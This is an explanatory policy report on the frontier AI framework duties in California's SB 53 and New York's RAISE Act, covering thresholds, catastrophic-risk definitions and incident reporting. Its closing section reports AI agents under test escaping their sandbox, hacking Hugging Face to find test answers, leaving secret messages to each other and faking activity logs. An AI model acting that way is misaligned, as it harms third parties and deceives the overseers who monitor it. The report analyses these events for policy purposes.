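# The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

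## From voluntary safety frameworks to two state laws

California and New York require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), applies from 1 January 2027. Catastrophic risk means, in outline, the danger that an AI model will contribute to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Neither legislature prescribed how safe a model has to be. Each developer chooses its own tests and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them or misrepresenting them.

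### Frontier developers and their voluntary frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable general-purpose models available. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Progress has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the frontier models are generally those that took the most computation to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. Both states therefore identify frontier developers by the amount of computation they use, and apply the framework duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

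Several of these companies had published safety frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and in a letter supporting SB 53 it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. The same committee reproduced the letter in its analysis of 11 September 2025, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Such a framework is based on capability thresholds. The company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and describes the level at which each becomes a serious concern. It tests its models against those levels. When a model reaches or approaches one, the company is supposed to apply the safeguards it has set for that level.

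The committee's July analysis gives two examples, both from documents that companies published alongside their models. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the next level within months, which would mean it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold. The committee thought these thresholds were also useful outside the companies, because independent experts can test a model against the same level to check whether the developer's report was accurate.

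### Why legislators wanted a legal duty

The Legislature gave its reasons for acting in the findings that open SB 53. In section 1(l) of the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. But it also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public, and it concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardized and objective.

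The finding includes no company names or figures, so it is better read as a political judgement than as a measured result. It was also a late addition to the bill, whose July text stated only that developers had voluntarily committed to safety protocols and to releasing the results of risk assessments. The legislative record does contain some support for the criticism. In July, the committee observed that the documents companies publish with their models vary widely in detail, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

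The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, put the point more bluntly. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), one of them, Secure AI Project, argued with its allies that companies were managing these risks themselves, with no requirement to tell the public how they did so or to report serious incidents. The same letter described the bill's demands as minimal compared with what companies were already doing. That invites an obvious reply, namely that a law requiring what companies already do will change little. Anthropic's letter supplied an answer. Without SB 53, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. (Anthropic was not a neutral witness. It already published a framework, so a duty that bound its rivals would cost it comparatively little.)

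A further gap concerned conduct more than disclosure. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned, pointed out that a company might skip the procedure in its own safety policy when releasing a model, and create a clear risk, without violating any existing law. The report was discussing whistleblowers, whose legal protection often depends on their reporting a violation of law. But the point applies to voluntary frameworks generally, since a framework only records what the company said it would do unless some law attaches a consequence to breaching it.

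### SB 1047 and the California Report

SB 53 was the second attempt at regulating frontier AI by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. In 2024 he had introduced a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which covered models trained with 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the committee's summary, developers would have needed comprehensive safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the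 computation used to train it, or 30% for repeat offences.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with its aim, writing in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", but objected to its design. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

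The first of these objections applies almost as well to SB 53, which also selects developers by the size of their training runs and then by their revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made the same point in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of powerful models. The two bills differed mainly in how heavy their obligations were.

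After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach summed up as "trust but verify".

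Trust meant that developers would remain responsible for their own safety practices and disclose them. The working group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a historical warning, because frontier AI companies likewise know the most about the risks of their products. The group said explicitly that disclosure could not replace verification. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and the group thought developers could not adequately understand such a fast-moving technology alone. Outside evaluators would bring greater numbers, more varied expertise, and independence from the developer's commercial interests. The group expected disclosure and verification together to make companies compete towards better safety practice, because departures from it would be visible.

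### How SB 53 changed during 2025

SB 53 contained no framework duty for its first six months. The California Senate's *Senate Supplemental File #3* (2025) shows that the version the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The duty was added in July, after the California Report. Senator Scott Wiener announced it in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and presented it as turning into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. He also noted that the US Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI.

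A week later the Assembly committee tightened the bill. Its amendments required developers to state their capability thresholds and what they would do on reaching each one. They extended the ban on false statements to cover a developer's compliance with its own document, then known as a "safety and security protocol". They also added annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee justified the audits by arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing that developers would define their own protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

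Most of the narrowing came in September. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that reproduces the official digest of each version, indicates that the amendments of 2 September removed the audits. The amendments of 5 September rewrote the framework duty. The table compares the text as the committee amended it in July with the text that became law.

| Subject | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Core verbs | Write, implement, publish | Write, implement, comply with, publish |
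| Level of description | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can promptly shut down models it controls | No such item |
| Reproducibility | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the risk assessments | No such item |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Publish on the developer's website | Send a confidential summary to the state |
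| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

The committee's September analysis lists further concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. But the enacted text contains no grace period for correcting violations. The July amendments would have given developers 30 days to correct the least serious ones, and the trade associations asked for at least 60.

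Dropping the audits mattered most, because they were the bill's main way to carry out the "verify" half of the California Report's formula. SB 53 as enacted gives no outsider a right to inspect whether a developer is following its framework. Checking depends on incident reports, employees who come forward, and readers who compare what a company published with what they can see of its conduct.

The words "comply with" were absent from the bill's text in mid-July, despite Bauer-Kahan's description of the bill, but were present by 5 September. The official digest of the final act still omits them and mentions only a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A summary that relies on the digest will therefore miss the duty to comply with the framework, on which much of the law depends.

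The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, a much narrower margin than in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), he gave the state's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents as one of his reasons. The accompanying announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the law would protect the public while helping innovation.

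New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a different bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In March 2026, a chapter amendment (a bill that changes a newly signed law) replaced the original text with a version based on the structure of California's law.

### The duties as a chain

The two laws now share a sequence of duties, set out in article 44-B of New York's General Business Law and section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. For the California section, this report uses AGORA's copy of the 2025 act.

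Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, implement it, comply with it, and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The framework must address ten listed topics. The duties to implement and comply with it require the company to do what it wrote, and publication lets people outside the company know what it has committed to. Under section 22757.15, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek.

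Subdivision (b) covers changes to the framework. Paragraph (1) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. The developer may weaken the framework, but if it makes a material modification, paragraph (2) requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Finally, subdivision (e) forbids a large frontier developer from materially misstating how it is implementing its framework or whether it is complying with it. A companion clause applies to every frontier developer, large or not, and covers statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Because the scheme has no auditor, much of what the public learns about compliance will come from the developer itself, so the value of the earlier duties depends heavily on this ban.

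## Which developers must publish a framework

Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework. Section 22757.11 of California's code, in AGORA's copy, defines that term using three others, and together they set four conditions that a company must meet: its model is a foundation model, training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the company trained the model or began to, and it had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Section 1420 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definitions almost word for word, so the analysis below applies to both states unless it mentions a difference.

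### The four tests

To count as a foundation model, a model must have learned from broad data, be designed to produce general output, and be adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences to predict how proteins fold would probably fail all three conditions. It would then fall outside both laws, however much computation its training took and whatever a malicious user could do with it.

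A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). This figure is a total, although the Assembly committee's September analysis describes the unit as operations per second, which is a rate. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at an average of 40% of that rate, would together perform 4×10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

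The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training through rewards) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations on the first run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1×10^26 in total, so it has a frontier model even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Operations are counted separately for each model, so if a developer trains two separate models with 8×10^25 operations each, neither is a frontier model. The definition does not mention abandoned runs, small experiments or the computation used to generate artificial training data, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether to include them.

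A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. Because intention counts, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run planned at 2×10^26 operations. Neither law provides for the status to lapse if the company later retires the model. Companies that only rent out chips, or only build products on someone else's model, are not frontier developers. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters.

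A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, directly or through intermediaries. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if a retail group with $3 billion in revenue controls it. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and neither law sets a percentage at which control begins.

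Since the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company's status can change only on 1 January. For example, a frontier developer that earned $350 million in 2025 and passes $500 million during 2026 does not have to publish a framework in 2026. On 1 January 2027 it becomes a large frontier developer and must publish one immediately, because the text includes no grace period. (New York's law starts to apply on the same day.) A company that took in only $420 million in 2026 stays below the threshold, even if its December sales would come to $700 million over a full year. A company that drops back under $500 million in 2027 leaves the category on 1 January 2028, after which neither law requires it to follow its framework.

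### Lighter duties for smaller frontier developers

A laboratory with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. It does not have to publish a framework, but with each new frontier model it must publish a transparency report, a short document about the model. It must also report to the state any critical safety incident, which the law defines as one of four kinds of serious event. The table shows how California divides developers.

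| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | None | Write, implement, comply with, publish and review yearly |
| Transparency report | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No further duty |
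| Internal use of models | None | Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or its management | The same for statements about the framework |
| Staff who work on safety incidents | No retaliation for protected reports | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the duties of large frontier developers with those of all frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, lists summaries of risk assessments as a requirement for all frontier developers, but section 22757.12(c)(2) requires them only from large ones. The civil penalty in section 22757.15 also applies only to large frontier developers.

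### Hard cases

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so that others can modify the model. Suppose company A publishes such an open-weight model after training it with 9×10^25 operations, and company B then adds 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run, which brings the total to 1.1×10^26 operations. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount. Neither company used that much itself, so on the most natural reading the model has no frontier developer.

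The Attorney General could answer that the threshold amount refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run no matter who carried it out. B would then be covered. But so would a hobbyist who spent a few dollars modifying an open-weight model trained with 2×10^26 operations, and the hobbyist would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the modified model. That fits badly with the Legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The narrower reading seems better, but the wording does not settle the question.

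In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the large model took 3×10^26 operations to train and the small one took 10^24, the small one is probably not a frontier model, because it is a new model with its own training run rather than a modification of the large one. New York's original text expressly covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The final text does not mention them. CSIS doubted that the reference would have helped for long, because other techniques might also produce small models with dangerous abilities.

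The law is clearer for well-funded laboratories with little revenue, though the outcome is odd. An independent start-up that raised $5 billion, trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and sold nothing would not have to publish a framework. The affiliate rule brings in the research subsidiaries of large technology companies, but not a start-up whose investors do not control it.

The definitions apply to foreign and American developers on the same terms. SB 53 does not mention nationality or headquarters, while New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The definitions do not settle whether California could collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. In practice, computation has mattered more than nationality. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek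 would fall below the laws' computation threshold. Yet tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer is over the thresholds for computation and revenue. Neither state requires transparency reports to include the amount of computation, and a privately held company might not publish its revenue. Even someone who knew how many chips a company used, and on which dates, might not be able to tell whether the law applied without knowing how busy the chips were. Over 20 days, the 100,000 chips described above would perform about 6.9×10^25 operations at 40% of capacity, which is below the threshold, and about 1.04×10^26 at 60%, which is above it.

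### How many developers qualify

Public counts rely heavily on Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation was used to train a model. Where it can, Epoch AI bases its estimate on the model's parameter count and the size of its data set, or on the amount of hardware and the length of the training run. When those details are unavailable, it infers the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. This method is cruder because a developer that trains more efficiently can reach the same score with fewer operations.

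As of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch's data (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover two companies, reasoning that both expected billions in revenue in the years ahead. However, the statutory test uses actual revenue from the preceding year, not projected revenue.

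Two is probably a minimum. All three models came out in 2025, and in October of that year Carnegie predicted that other major laboratories would soon cross the threshold. Counts also depend on which models are included. Epoch lists 33 publicly disclosed models at 10^25 operations or more, while CSIS lists about eighteen, perhaps because it counted only notable models still on the market. California has no public register of covered developers that could settle the question. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, so the state, at least, should learn which developers consider themselves covered.

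More recent evidence suggests that newer models do not always exceed the threshold. On 5 December 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less. The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply in the thread pointed out that Anthropic was referring to most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

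If this second-hand account is right, the law can leave out some of a covered company's highly capable models, which a count of companies would not show. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but its statutory framework and transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic could release a highly capable model trained with 9×10^25 operations without either state requiring a document about it.

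### Compute and revenue as proxies

The case for a computation threshold is largely practical. Training computation is a useful proxy for what a model can do, as Epoch AI argues from the link between computation and test scores. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group behind the California Report thought that computation thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers.

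The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises the thresholds as clear, cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 5×10^25 in 16 months and 2.5×10^25 in 32. The law would still cover the older, less efficient model but miss a newer one with the same ability.

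The threshold can also become too low. CSIS suggests that models at 10^26 operations might go for months without a serious incident while the frontier moves to 10^27. Epoch concluded from its projections that any rule based on computation must either cover many models or raise its threshold over time. Both criticisms can be true, because some developers use ever more computation while others learn to do more with less. Raising or lowering the threshold would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

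The revenue test, by contrast, is meant to identify developers that can afford the heavier duties, and the Assembly committee described large frontier developers as the "better-resourced" ones. But revenue is a property of the developer, and the working group had cautioned that thresholds based on such properties, such as headcount, might "inadvertently ignore key players". The Legislature's wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier does not really justify the test either, since a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations is unlikely to be far behind. If it could pay for the training run, it could probably also afford to write a framework.

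Measures other than revenue would cover more of these companies. The California Attorney General's copy of the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes among its criteria a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. Any of these would cover a start-up with billions of dollars in cash and no sales. But valuations move with the market, so a company could cross the $10 billion threshold without changing anything it does.

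The European Union relies less on a fixed number. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but it also lets the regulator designate models below that threshold based on factors such as test results, training cost and number of users. This would let the regulator cover distilled and unusually efficient models, but developers would be less certain in advance whether the law applies to them. California's Legislature chose the certainty of a fixed threshold, and acknowledged in finding (n) of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

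### The Department of Technology's yearly review

SB 53 deals with the ageing of its thresholds through an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether the definitions of the three "frontier" terms need changing, and in what way. Section 22757.14 requires it to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with alignment to any federal definition as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes
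- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will apply
- how simple that determination is
- whether people other than the developer can verify it

Numerical tests meet the last three criteria better than tests of a model's capabilities, which come late and are complicated to run. The current numerical tests do not meet all three well, however, because outsiders have trouble verifying computation. The committee's September analysis nonetheless says that the department may recommend definitions based on capabilities.

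The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Under the enacted text, the Legislature has to make them, so a threshold could stay in force even after everyone agreed it was out of date. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make some changes. But according to a passage that CSIS quotes, the Attorney General could not have added less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation.

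The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions by 1 June 2026 on its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which contains no recommendations. The state's register of mandated reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows no filing. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

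On 18 November 2026, the governor's office announced recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts and Cal OES. These recommendations are separate from the Department of Technology's review. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the Legislature adopted standards that broad, a company below both thresholds would have safety duties for the first time, and the thresholds would matter less. For now, the proposal leaves the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds unchanged.

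## What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what a large frontier developer must write about, because its framework doesn't have to cover any other risks. California defines the term in section 22757.11(c) (AGORA's copy), and New York defines it in section 1420(3) (the New York State Senate's text). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

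### Likelihood, contribution and scale

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material", or sets a probability for either. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A one-in-ten chance that a model will help someone carry out a mass poisoning is clearly material, but a one-in-a-million chance is harder to classify because the harm would be so great. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a risk meets these standards.

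The definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it. For instance, staff might use it internally, or thieves might be able to copy its weights from a server. The developer's contribution must be material, but it need not be the main cause. If a terrorist group builds a weapon with a model's help, the developer may have contributed materially by releasing the model, even though the group bears most of the blame.

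The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property losses do not count together, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

Property can be tangible or intangible, but section 22757.16 in California and section 1423 in New York exclude any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a bank's property and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts.

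The casualty figure was 100 until the amendments of 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Senator Scott Wiener at a hearing where that number came from. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later recalled.

### What the model has to do

The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

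- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Assembly committee's September analysis traces this list to the California Report, which recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible. In the committee's view, each item on the list used to require expert knowledge. The analysis also describes "systemic" risks, such as job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, which fall outside the definition however severe they are.

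A model's help with a weapons project counts even if a person is in charge throughout. A cyberattack, however, counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so the definition excludes a $5 billion attack in which a gang directs the model step by step, unless the model also evades control.

In many real attacks, humans and AI will share the work. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If a similar campaign threatened a billion dollars of damage, its status as a catastrophic risk would depend on whether the humans' share of the work amounted to "meaningful" oversight, a word neither law defines.

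The list of crimes also leaves out most accidents. A model might recommend the wrong drug doses and cause 60 patients to die. A human who made the same mistake would normally be guilty of manslaughter at most, and manslaughter is not on the list. Murder depends on a state of mind, and the definition gives no guidance on how to judge a model's state of mind.

### The three exclusions

Both laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in "substantially similar form", from something that is not a foundation model. The exclusion clearly applies when a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook. A developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

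The exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles public facts into something more useful. The committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and got guidance on how to acquire them. Much of that material was probably scattered across public sources. But if no public source combined it into comparable guidance, the answer was not available in "substantially similar form", and the exclusion should not apply. This reading fits the committee's explanation that a model can synthesise information, while a search engine only helps people find it.

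The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. This exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or anything done by a state or foreign government.

The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a faulty control system causes an explosion at a chemical plant and a model had only drafted the plant's maintenance emails, the explosion does not count. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, though by the developer rather than the model.

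### Testing the definition on short cases

The answers below assume that the risk is foreseeable and material.

| Possible event | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of fraudsters separately use a model to steal $2 billion in total | No | There is no single incident, and people direct the model |
| One unsupervised agent steals $2 billion from 10,000 accounts in a weekend | Probably | One continuous operation is probably a single incident |
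| An unsupervised cyberattack causes $900 million in damage and no injuries | No | The damage is below $1 billion |
| A model repeats weapon instructions from a public library book, and 200 people die | No | The information was already public |
| A model corrects a novice's failed attempts to make a nerve agent, and 200 people die | Yes | Tailored expert help is not available in similar form from a public source |

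The single-incident requirement excludes a great deal of harm. If a model enabled $50 million of fraud every week through unconnected scams, losses would reach $2.6 billion in a year, but the developer would not have to address them in its framework. "Incident" is not defined, so lawyers could argue about where one ends and the next begins. The 10,000 thefts in the table look like one incident because a single agent carried them out together, but that would be less clear if the agent had spread them over eight months.

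The $900 million case is less clear than the table makes it look. A catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, and nobody can predict the cost of an attack to within 10%. A model that could do $900 million of damage to one target could probably do more than $1 billion to another. So before any attack, the developer would have trouble arguing that its framework could ignore the danger. The figure matters much more after an attack that did cost $900 million, because different rules determine what the developer has to report.

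### Critical safety incidents

A developer must address a catastrophic risk in its framework before anything has gone wrong. A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened, and every frontier developer must report it to the state. Section 22757.11(d) in California and section 1420(4) in New York list four kinds:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
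2. **Catastrophic harm.** Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

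Summaries often get these categories wrong. Loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but at the August hearing Bauer-Kahan described it as reportable only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A background paper for the same hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and so omits deception. Bauer-Kahan's broader complaint was still sound. A cyberattack can be very serious without injuring anyone or costing a billion dollars, and unless it involves deception of the developer, the state may never receive a report.

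The text on catastrophic harm is ambiguous. Suppose a model helps a group release a nerve agent in a crowded station, where it could easily have killed hundreds, but only 12 people die. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and that the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. On a narrower reading, such a risk materialises only when the harm passes one of the two thresholds. This reading seems more natural, since the definition describes a risk of harm on that scale, but it would mean the developer did not have to report the attack under this heading.

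If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither state would require the developer to report the theft as a compromise of weights. Yet the danger of such a theft is one reason the definition of catastrophic risk covers storage, and a framework must describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required reports of thefts that could lead to safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The September amendments added a requirement that the theft result in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, objected that anyone with full control of a model could train its safeguards away.

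California's whistleblower provisions kept a somewhat wider definition. Under section 1107 of the Labor Code, a compromise of model weights counts even if it causes only property damage or loss, and the model need not be a frontier model. The definition helps determine which employees are protected, since they must be responsible for work on the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

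### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test answers, which they inferred might be stored there. The paper quotes a Politico report of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access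 to Hugging Face's customer data.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which closely matches two items in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody reported a death, an injury, or property damage approaching $1 billion, so the categories that depend on the scale of harm did not apply. KQED cited the lack of such harm as one reason OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, and added that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

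State officials agreed that the intrusion was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Wiener told Pho he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it.

The conclusion is weaker for deception, which requires no actual harm. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local also reported that METR, an AI research nonprofit, had found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow gave the agency's view.

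Cal OES could answer that a test of hacking with reduced safeguards invites attempts to evade controls, or that the agents' behaviour did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second answer is hard to assess because the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. In a statement that Mission Local published in September, the agency said only that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable.

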